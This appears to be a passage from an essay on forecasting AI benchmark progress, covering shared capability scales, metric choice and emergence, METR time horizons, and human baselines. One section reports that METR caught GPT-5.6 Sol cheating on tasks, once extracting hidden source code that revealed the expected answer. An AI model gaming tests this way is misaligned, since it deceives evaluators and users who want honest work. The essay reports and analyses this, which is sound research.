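A benchmark is informative only while models get some but not all of its questions right, which for many tests is a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, work around this by placing models and benchmarks on a shared scale. They assume that a model with capability $C$ gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty $D$:

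$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose capability $C$ equals a benchmark's difficulty $D$ scores 50 percent. The constant $\alpha$ measures how steeply scores rise with capability, and is large when the questions are all about equally hard. $D$ and $\alpha$ vary by benchmark, but a model's $C$ is the same on all of them. If two models took different tests, other models that took both tests make it possible to compare them.

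Ho and colleagues estimated these values from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the units, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The estimates didn't use dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume the roughly steady growth.

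Capability also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$C = k\ln F + b,$$

where $F$ is training compute and $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Llama models, each with four models trained in the same way, they estimated $k$ at 0.168. A tenfold step then adds 0.39 units. The three families gave values of $k$ between 0.12 and 0.20, so the estimate is fairly uncertain.

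Combining the two formulas shows where the geometric model fits in. On any one benchmark, the score follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. Near the top, the gap shrinks as a power law with exponent $k\alpha$, so

$$f = 1-10^{-k\alpha}.$$

Near the ceiling, a benchmark with a slope of 1 has a closing fraction of 32 percent, and one with a slope of 3 has a closing fraction of 69 percent. Two benchmarks can thus have very different closing fractions even when models improve at the same rate, because one benchmark's questions vary more in difficulty than the other's.

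The model is a simplification because no single number captures everything a system can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the model explained 71 percent of the variance on average. The model also can't account for the changes of pace in the table above. If capability grows steadily, the logit gain on every benchmark should be constant, yet it tripled on FrontierMath and fell sharply on ARC-AGI-2. At least one of those series must reflect something besides general capability, such as specialised training or a change in the test.

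The success of the combined scale doesn't show that individual benchmarks follow S-curves either. Ho and colleagues, as Owen had, also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent. In tests on held-out scores, the line explained 86.8 percent of the variance and the S-curve 86.4 percent, but another standard measure of fit slightly favoured the S-curve. More than a thousand scores weren't enough to show which shape fits better, although the two give different forecasts for any benchmark close to its maximum.

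The rate of growth on the combined scale can also change. Ho and colleagues found a possible break in the spring of 2024, when annual growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. However, their method also reported an acceleration, on average, in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Still, a forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because developers were about to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

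Epoch AI's continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore kept rising in a nearly straight line while scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath approached their maximums.

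The capability scale has no ceiling, so it has no remaining gap to which a geometric model could apply. It also has no built-in human level. A forecaster could add one by treating people as another AI model. If people score a share $h$ on a benchmark, their capability is $D+\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$. Because people and AI systems find different things difficult, human level could fall at a different point on the scale for each benchmark.

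## How does the choice of score change the forecast?

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the individual benchmarks show the same models progressing differently, and neither is wrong. Even a system that improves in a simple way can seem to stall, accelerate sharply or improve steadily, depending on how researchers score it.

### One series, several scores

Suppose a system works through tasks step by step, and each new generation makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

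| Score | First | Second | Third | Fourth | How progress looks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Error per step | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | halves each time |
| Accuracy per step | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% | approaches a limit |
| Success on a ten-step task | 35% | 60% | 78% | 88% | slows down |
| Success on a 100-step task | 0.003% | 0.6% | 8% | 28% | takes off |
| Task length completed half the time (steps) | 6.6 | 13.5 | 27 | 55 | grows exponentially |
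| Negative base-10 logarithm of the error | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | follows a straight line |

Every row follows from the first. If $\varepsilon$ is the error per step, accuracy per step is $1-\varepsilon$. To complete a task of $n$ steps, the system has to get all of them right. If the steps are equally hard and the errors are independent, the chance of success is

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

To get the task length in the fifth row, fix the success rate at some value $q$, here one half, and solve for $n$:

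$$n_q = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $-\varepsilon$ when errors are rare. For a success rate of one half, the horizon is about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps, so it doubles whenever the error halves. Each halving adds $\log_{10}2$, or about 0.3, to the value in the last row. Fogelson and colleagues use the horizon formula to explain why time horizons might grow exponentially. If the error falls as a power law in compute, and compute grows exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially.

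The error per step fits the geometric model exactly, since each generation closes 50 percent of the gap. Scores on the ten-step task fit it roughly, with successive generations closing 38, 44 and 47 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On the 100-step task they close 0.6, 7 and 22 percent, so the model fits poorly because it assumes a constant fraction.

Converting one score into another can't change when the system overtakes people, as long as people's results are converted the same way. Someone who gets 2 percent of steps wrong would complete 82 percent of ten-step tasks and have a horizon of 34 steps. In every row, the system passes that person between the third and fourth generations.

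The forecasts differ because forecasters extrapolate the score itself. Suppose three generations exist and a forecaster wants to know when the system will complete half of all 100-step tasks. A geometric curve through the last two scores on those tasks gives 7.9 more generations. Assuming that the horizon keeps doubling gives 1.9, which is correct in this example. On the ten-step task, a straight line through the last two scores would pass 100 percent within two generations.

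### When errors cluster or the system corrects them

Real errors are rarely independent. If a task counts as a success only when every step is right, the first mistake fails it and later mistakes make no difference. Errors concentrated in a few tasks therefore cause fewer failures than the same number spread evenly. In an extreme case, a system with an average error rate of 10 percent might get every step wrong on one task in ten and make no errors on the others. It would complete 90 percent of tasks of any length, and the horizon formula would no longer apply.

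In a milder, more realistic case, the error is 2 percent per step on half of the tasks and 18 percent on the rest. The average is still 10 percent, but the system completes 48 percent of ten-step tasks instead of 35, and its horizon rises from 6.6 steps to 9.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check on real work. In October, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks contained twice as many equal, independent steps, the agents would succeed on only 21 percent of them (46 percent squared). The estimates for March were 23 and 13 percent, while the same formula predicts 5 percent for the longer tasks. Success therefore falls with length much more slowly than the formula predicts. This may be partly because longer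 tasks involve other kinds of work. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

Correcting errors can lengthen the horizon even if a system makes as many errors as before. If a system makes errors on 10 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 1 percent, and its horizon rises from 6.6 steps to 69. If it then misses half as many errors, the horizon doubles to 138. A forecaster who recorded only the initial mistakes would see no progress. Repeated attempts also help when there is a reliable way to check the result. Three independent attempts raise a 35 percent success rate to 72 percent.

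### Sudden jumps

On a test of a hundred 100-step tasks, the first two generations in the table would most likely score zero, and the fourth would score around 28. Anyone who had seen only the zeros before could easily conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concludes that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

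In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers' choice of score produces many of these jumps. Their explanation uses the formula above, with each token as a step. A model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time will get a whole five-digit answer right 3 percent of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90 percent, it will get the whole answer right 59 percent of the time. If researchers instead count the wrong digits, the expected number falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in proportion to the error rate per digit.

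Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of score on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, the scores jumped at the largest size. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, which counts the tokens that have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly with size.

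They also generated more test questions, because a test with 100 questions can't detect a success rate of 0.1 percent. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. I find this the more convincing of the two experiments because it keeps the original score and still shows gradual improvement.

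For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. BIG-bench uses 39 preferred metrics, but an earlier researcher's hand-made list of emergent abilities involved only four of them. Two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the listed cases. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only for ranking the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't compare this share with how often BIG-bench uses the two metrics, which weakens the evidence, because many of the cases would involve a common metric anyway. The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were public, so the researchers could rescore them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to its options. The jumps then disappeared.

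Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergent abilities on purpose, by training small networks on image tasks and scoring them with sharper metrics. Nobody had previously claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) links to the gentler metrics that vision researchers use.

There are good objections to the conclusion that emergence is a mirage. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five, so the jump in useful answers is real even if accuracy on each digit improves gradually. The mathematical model also assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but note that the model still reproduces the published jumps qualitatively.

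Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that retraining a model from different random starts can produce two separate groups of scores, one low and one high. The average over many training runs may then rise smoothly with scale while individual models jump, so a forecast extrapolated from the average could be badly wrong about the next model.

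### Why multiple-choice accuracy loses its link to scale

Switching to a smoother score doesn't always make performance easier to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 paper also led by Schaeffer, examines each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the right answer among everything it could write next. The probabilities of the options in the question are then rescaled to add up to one. Finally, the model gets a point if the right option has the highest probability. At each stage, the researchers measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute.

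On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 percent had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage, but only 40 percent did after the rescaling. Turning the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further. The Brier score did no better than the rescaled probabilities, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.6. More compute often raises the probabilities of both right and wrong options, because the model learns what a plausible answer looks like. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of a wrong one can vary by several orders of magnitude.

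According to the paper, these fluctuations don't average out over a benchmark. But the models it tested had at most 13 billion parameters, a size at which GPT-3 was still close to guessing on MMLU. A strong model that gives the right option a probability above one half will answer correctly no matter how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. The finding therefore applies mainly to the lower and middle parts of the curve, where the geometric model was already unreliable.

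### Ratings and win rates

Games offer a clean example of two scores that contain the same information. A chess player's Elo rating has no fixed maximum, but a win rate can't exceed 100 percent. If we ignore draws, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent is expected to win with probability

$$w = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

Suppose a program starts level with a human champion and gains 200 rating points with each tenfold step in compute. Its rating rises in a straight line, while its win rate against the champion goes from 50 percent to 76, 91, 97 and 99. The win rate follows the logistic S-curve from the previous section, which near the top becomes a geometric curve that closes 68 percent of the remaining gap to 100 percent at each step.

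Fogelson and colleagues describe a third version, called Bradley–Terry strength, in which a player's chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength. When Elo ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength grows as a power law of compute. Studies of Hex, Pentago and Connect Four have found this pattern, as have historical comparisons of chess and Go programs.

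In chess, the win rate against people stopped being informative once cheap phones could beat world champions. Further progress shows up only when programs play each other. Ratings can also have a ceiling. In some games, a program's rating against perfect play levels off as it gets more time to compute each move.

### Turning loss upside down

Forecasters can also make progress look slower by inverting a score. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. Compute therefore has to rise with the 20th power of Ord's accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as much compute. By the same calculation, data has to rise with the 11th power of accuracy and parameters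 with the 13th.

The arithmetic is right, but the number depends on how improvement is defined. Lowering the loss from 6 to 3, as in Ord's example, raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the next token from 1 in 403 to 1 in 20. By that measure, the same millionfold increase in compute improves the model twentyfold.

The forecast also depends on whether the loss includes the floor. Halving only the reducible loss takes the roughly 90-fold increase in compute mentioned earlier. But with the Chinchilla law's floor of 1.69, Ord's accuracy can never exceed 0.59, so no amount of compute can double the accuracy of a model with a loss of 3 and an accuracy of 0.33. Ord points out that the Chinchilla curve scales worse than a power law, as we would expect from a law with a floor when the calculation uses the whole loss.

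Ord makes a similar point about a chart of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the percentage of correct answers on school competition mathematics rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ord sees severe diminishing returns, because each equal gain takes exponentially more compute. But the same line is favorable compared with the geometric model, because equal gains in points close a growing share of the remaining gap.

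Ord leaves open the possibility that scaling is a good investment, because financial returns could rise much faster than technical quality. If they grow faster than the compute spent, each further investment becomes more profitable. His argument shows how much compute a given reduction in loss takes, but not the financial value of that reduction.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces abstract steps with human working time. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 software-related tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where these times are missing or unusable, as with 29 percent of the tasks, METR uses an expert's value instead. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times,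 and METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the system's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$. A larger $\alpha$ means a more capable system, and a larger $\beta$ means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. When $p(t) = 1/2$, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

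GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then seemed to speed up, but the pace depends partly on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) reports that switching to the current suite shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 100-fold at the first rate and about 300-fold at the second. The trend became steeper because the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent.

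Multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also did better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fit. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a trend line that starts around GPT-4 includes some easy doublings, which is a reason to be cautious about extending it.

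#### The choice of success rate

The horizon shrinks rapidly as the required success rate rises. If tasks consist of equal, independent steps, the 80 percent horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50 percent one. In METR's early results, it was roughly five times shorter. If the logistic curve with that fivefold ratio held at higher success rates, the 99 percent horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50 percent one, compared with 69 times for equal steps. On that curve, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of just over three minutes.

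METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent reliability because, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If 2 percent of the tasks at every length were impossible, no system would have a 99 percent horizon. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar. If so, the system in this example would need 7.7 doublings to complete at 99 percent reliability the tasks it now completes at 50 percent, which would take about two and a half years at four months per doubling.

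The trends may be less alike on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. The OpenAI success rates quoted earlier suggest the same. A logistic curve fitted at the geometric midpoints of the two task-length ranges gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. These last figures are very rough because they extend the curve far below two hours, but they show how the same results can suggest either rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

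#### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

The estimated 50 percent horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR (2026) treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

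| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The first and last figures differ by about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

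For a user who wants honest work, cheating is a failure. But counting all cheating attempts as failures, or all as successes, gives a biased measure of ability, because a model that cheats might or might not have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

Most of this disagreement would not be visible in a bounded score, such as the success rate on one-hour tasks. If success falls with task length as METR's fivefold ratio implies, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 89, 98 and 99 percent on those tasks.

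#### Is human level on this scale?

An AI system with an 11-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take people 11 hours. Those times come only from people who succeeded, so no point on the scale represents the ability of a person who can work for 11 hours. METR could calculate a horizon for people by plotting their success rates against task length, but the result would depend on which people took part and how long they could keep trying. Someone with every relevant skill and unlimited time might have no finite horizon.

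Ratings avoid this problem because every rated player has a position on the scale. Forecasters who use time horizons have to choose a threshold themselves, as they did for the superhuman coder.

Longer tasks also bring in work that is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But a single time horizon can't represent both this growth and the systems' weaker results. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

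### Choosing a score by what it is for

Fogelson and colleagues argue that forecasters should choose a score by how much people value each improvement. They imagine two software engineers, who might use the same AI agent. One has to check the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Once the agent succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, this engineer has little left to gain, and the same is true near the top of any score that has a maximum. The other engineer wants to delegate the longest task possible at an acceptable risk of failure, and keeps benefiting as the horizon grows.

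Reliability can be scored in different ways. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a financial analysis test correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 percent, if it failed the remaining questions every time, to 92.5 percent, if it failed each of them only once. A user who can spot bad answers and try again cares about the single-attempt rate, while a company that runs the same analysis unattended every week cares more about the five-attempt score. IBTimes UK also describes a legal test that gives a score of zero for a single invented citation, a severe rule that a lawyer could reasonably want.

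Sometimes only rank matters. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of 0.1 points is as good as a lead of 20. Even a correct forecast that the gap between two models will shrink to almost nothing would then be of little use to the runner-up. If chance affects the result, the expected win rate is a better guide than rank alone.

The harm caused by each error may also change as systems become more capable. Suppose errors become half as common each year, but each one does three times as much harm as the year before. The error rate falls towards zero while expected harm rises by 50 percent a year. Fogelson and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the frequency of misbehaviour can be a poor measure of the harm it does.

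However, the score that people value may not be the easiest to extrapolate. In the opening example, a customer might care only about success on 100-step tasks, but the error per step gives a much better forecast. It is sensible to extrapolate the steadier score and then convert the result, but this works only if the conversion is accurate. If errors are independent and every task has a 1.25 percent error per step, the success rate on 100-step tasks is 28 percent. If half of the tasks have an error of 0.25 percent per step and the other half 2.25 percent, the average error is the same but the success rate is 44 percent. Forecasters therefore need some results on long tasks to check the conversion, even if they base the trend on short ones.

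## What counts as human level, and what if the test is wrong?

A forecast of when AI will match people needs a human score as well as a curve, and a single test can have several human scores. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues report that unspecialised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 34.5 percent of the questions correctly. They estimate expert-level accuracy at about 89.8 percent. GPT-3 passed the crowd workers in 2020 with 43.9 percent, but GPT-4 was still short of the experts in 2023 with 86.4 percent. On a geometric curve through RoBERTa's and GPT-4's scores, with a ceiling of 100 percent, the two human levels are 4.6 tenfold increases in training compute apart, or six and a half years at the recent growth rate.

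Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy without having any group of experts sit the whole test. They used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the real exams the questions came from, such as around 87 percent on the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where they had no such figure. The estimate is therefore the score of an imaginary person who is near the top in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects at once. A real doctor would presumably do much worse on the test as a whole.

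Small errors in the estimated expert score matter because the curve is nearly flat near that level. The same curve reaches expert level at 1.3 times GPT-4's compute if experts would score 87 percent, 5 times if they would score 89.8 percent, and 20 times if they would score 92 percent. Epoch AI made a similar forecast for BIG-bench, in which models pass a human level of 80 percent at around 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with about a 90 percent chance of doing so by 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The eightfold range between those two figures doesn't include any uncertainty about the human level itself.

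### The expert score as a ceiling

The expert score may not be the highest a model can reach, even if the model learns from human text. A reader of Finnveden's 2020 post asked how such a model could become more intelligent than the people who wrote the text. Finnveden answered that people make partly independent mistakes, so the answer most people would choose can be better than a typical person's. For example, if three people each get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, a majority vote gets about 90 percent right. He added that further training on a task might draw out abilities that no individual author had.

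The MMLU extrapolation in the comments on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* used a ceiling of 100 percent. The table shows the same extrapolation with the expert estimate as the ceiling.

| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 89.8% |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa's gap (points) | 72.1 | 61.9 |
| GPT-3.5's gap | 30.0 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4's gap | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| Closing fraction, RoBERTa to GPT-3.5 | 31% | 38% |
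| Closing fraction, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 36% | 64% |
| Compute needed to reach 89.8% | 4 to 6 times GPT-4's | never reached |

With the lower ceiling, progress seems to be speeding up sharply, yet AI never catches the experts. The jump from 38 to 64 percent isn't good evidence against that ceiling, because it depends on the mismatched middle point. With the corrected figures, the fraction rises steeply under either ceiling, from 10 to 56 percent or from 12 to 78. A forecaster can't determine which ceiling is right from three points this rough.

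The two versions predict similar next scores. If each uses its later closing fraction, a tenfold increase over GPT-4's compute gives 91.4 percent with the higher ceiling and 88.6 percent with the lower one. That difference of less than three points determines whether AI is forecast to have overtaken experts.

Google's Gemini Ultra soon scored both below and above the human-level line, depending on how it chose its answers. According to *Gemini* (2023), the model scored 84.0 percent on MMLU when it gave its most likely answer. It scored 90.0 percent when Google had it reason through each question 32 times and take the majority answer, falling back on its most likely answer if too few attempts agreed. GPT-4 gained less from the same procedure, going from 84.2 to 87.3 percent.

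So Gemini Ultra was either 5.8 points below the expert estimate or 0.2 above it. The 0.2-point lead is smaller than the test's sampling error and much smaller than the uncertainty in the expert estimate, which rests partly on guesses. It still breaks the fit with a ceiling of 89.8, because a gap of −0.2 has no logarithm. The model o3 later scored 92.9 percent, which left no doubt that the ceiling was too low.

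### One person, an average or a panel

The human scores for ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, come from 407 volunteers who worked through candidate tasks on computers in a conference room (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). Most tasks contained one puzzle, and some contained several. The volunteers succeeded in 62 percent of their attempts at individual puzzles, including many puzzles that the designers later dropped. For the final test the figure was 66 percent, or 75 percent with the results grouped by task. Every task in the final test was solved by at least two people, so a panel of people can be credited with 100 percent.

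The table shows when the leading AI system would have reached each level if its score had followed a geometric curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. The curve passes through the scores from May 2025 (3.0 percent) and February 2026 (84.6 percent).

| Choice of human level | Score | Date reached |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts at all candidate puzzles | 62% | October 2025 |
| Attempts at puzzles in the final test | 66% | October 2025 |
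| Results grouped by task | 75% | December 2025 |
| Panel, with every task solved by someone | 100% | never |

Fitting a straight line or an S-curve to the same scores would move the first three dates roughly one to two months later. Those dates are close together because scores were rising fast. The panel's score, by contrast, is also the ceiling. The best system had reached 95.0 percent by September 2026, and if its gap kept shrinking by 18 percent a month, it would take about eight more months to get within one point of the panel.

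Even the average depends on how researchers combine the results. Between two and ten people tried each task. Suppose two people try one task and both solve it, while ten try another and two solve it. Averaging the two tasks' success rates gives 60 percent, but counting all the attempts together gives 33 percent, because 4 of the 12 succeeded. Both calculations are valid, but the first gives more weight to tasks that few people tried.

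The panel scored 100 percent partly because Chollet and colleagues removed any task that fewer than two people could solve. The score therefore shows that people can do these tasks, but not how a panel would do on new ones. A larger panel also scores higher. If each person had a 66 percent chance on every puzzle and their successes were independent, the chance that at least one person would solve a given puzzle would be 88 percent with two people and nearly 100 percent with ten. On the earlier ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC* (2024) found that for 98.8 percent of tasks, at least one of about ten online participants succeeded, with three attempts each. *H-ARC* expects that figure to rise with a thousand participants.

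Pooling helps AI systems as well. The winning entry in the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 competition solved 20 percent of the hidden tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49 percent were solved by at least one entry. Comparing a single AI system with a panel of people therefore sets a much harder standard than comparing it with one person, or comparing a panel of systems with a panel of people.

#### How the designers collected the baseline

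ARC-AGI-1 had no official human score from a large group tested under consistent conditions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried its private tasks, scored 97 and 98 percent, and together solved all of them. Chollet and colleagues write that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 passed the "nominal human baseline" for the first time. Its top score was 88 percent, still well below both testers' scores, though on a different hidden set. Outside researchers had tested crowd workers on the public tasks, but Chollet and colleagues warn that such results vary with who takes part, their motivation, the time allowed and the interface.

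The ARC-AGI-2 team ran its own human testing sessions, with a tutorial, a purpose-built interface and tasks in random order. The team also balanced the public and hidden sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. This lets a forecaster compare a model's score on the hidden tasks with a human score from the public ones. None of the background factors recorded, including occupation, programming skill and experience with mathematics, was clearly related to performance. The choice of participants therefore seems to matter less than on MMLU, where crowd workers scored 55 points below the expert estimate.

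The averages may understate what the same people could have done with more time or a reward for persistence. Looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they got right, on top of a fixed payment, so it made sense to give up quickly on a hard task and look for an easier one.

Sources disagree even on the typical time per task. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the next test in the series, gives about five minutes. Switching between the two figures would change a time horizon based on these puzzles by almost a full doubling.

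### When people disagree with the answer key

A low human score may mean that the questions are hard or that they lack one clear answer. In the second case, a model can match people on the test without matching them at the task. This was the central point of an exchange between Finnveden and a researcher in natural language processing, in the comments on his 2020 post.

The researcher's main example was SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2020 that models had reached essentially human level on it about a year after its release. The researcher thought this showed mainly that the human scores were low. Some of the tests ask people to decide whether one sentence follows from another. People read the sentences and apply the instructions differently, and sometimes split into two camps. On such questions, a model can look as good as a person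 by making a plausible guess. The researcher used the term "noise ceiling" for the score above which a data set no longer distinguishes better models from worse ones.

The effect is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Suppose 80 percent of the questions on a test are clear. On the rest, 60 percent of people favour one answer and 40 percent another, and the answer key records one randomly chosen person's answer.

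| | Correct on clear questions | Agreement with the key on unclear questions | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful person | 99% | 52% | 89.6% |
| Model that always picks the popular reading | 97% | 60% | 89.6% |
| Best possible score | 100% | 60% | 92.0% |

The person agrees with the key on 52 percent of the unclear questions because two randomly chosen people both pick the popular answer 36 percent of the time and both pick the other one 16 percent. The model ties with the person overall but makes three times as many mistakes on the questions that have a right answer. It could beat people on this test and still be less reliable than they are. A forecaster who set the ceiling at 100 percent would also be expecting eight points that no system can get except by luck.

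Finnveden accepted that a model that beat people on every question anyone could think of would be much harder to build. He didn't think that was the right standard, because people and machines are good at different things, and a machine that was better at everything would be vastly better at most things. His example was chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but he believed that teams of people and computers still did better than computers alone. Judging chess programs by whether they beat people in every situation would have put the date they overtook people at least 20 years too late.

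That is a good reply to the demand for superiority everywhere, but it doesn't remove the noise ceiling. Win rates in chess can keep separating strong players from stronger ones because the result of a game doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a sentence. Many language tests have no comparable measure.

They also disagreed about what benchmark scores imply for everyday use. Finnveden guessed that 90 percent on most of these benchmarks would correspond to at least 99 percent in everyday interactions, because the designers had picked unusually difficult and ambiguous questions. The researcher replied that designers mostly pick questions that are easy to use and likely to show progress, and that models with high scores on MultiNLI, a well-known test of sentence pairs, would break down within five minutes of someone playing with them. The researcher also mentioned the Penn Treebank, an old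 collection of newspaper sentences with their grammar marked up. Models now make fewer errors on it than its own annotations are estimated to contain, but nobody considers grammar solved in a way that carries over to other tasks.

Finnveden thought GPT-3 was less open to this objection because it saw only a few examples from each test, so it had little chance to learn tricks that work only on that test. He thought a model that did well on dozens of benchmarks this way would probably do well on similar tasks too. That is plausible, and it makes a broad average better evidence than any single score. But the argument doesn't help with questions that people can't agree on.

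The researcher suggested two kinds of test that are harder to pass with plausible guesses. One changes a question slightly and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should. The other searches for questions on which people agree and the model is wrong. Both lower the model's score while leaving people's scores high, so they show a gap where an ordinary test would show none.

### When the answer key is wrong

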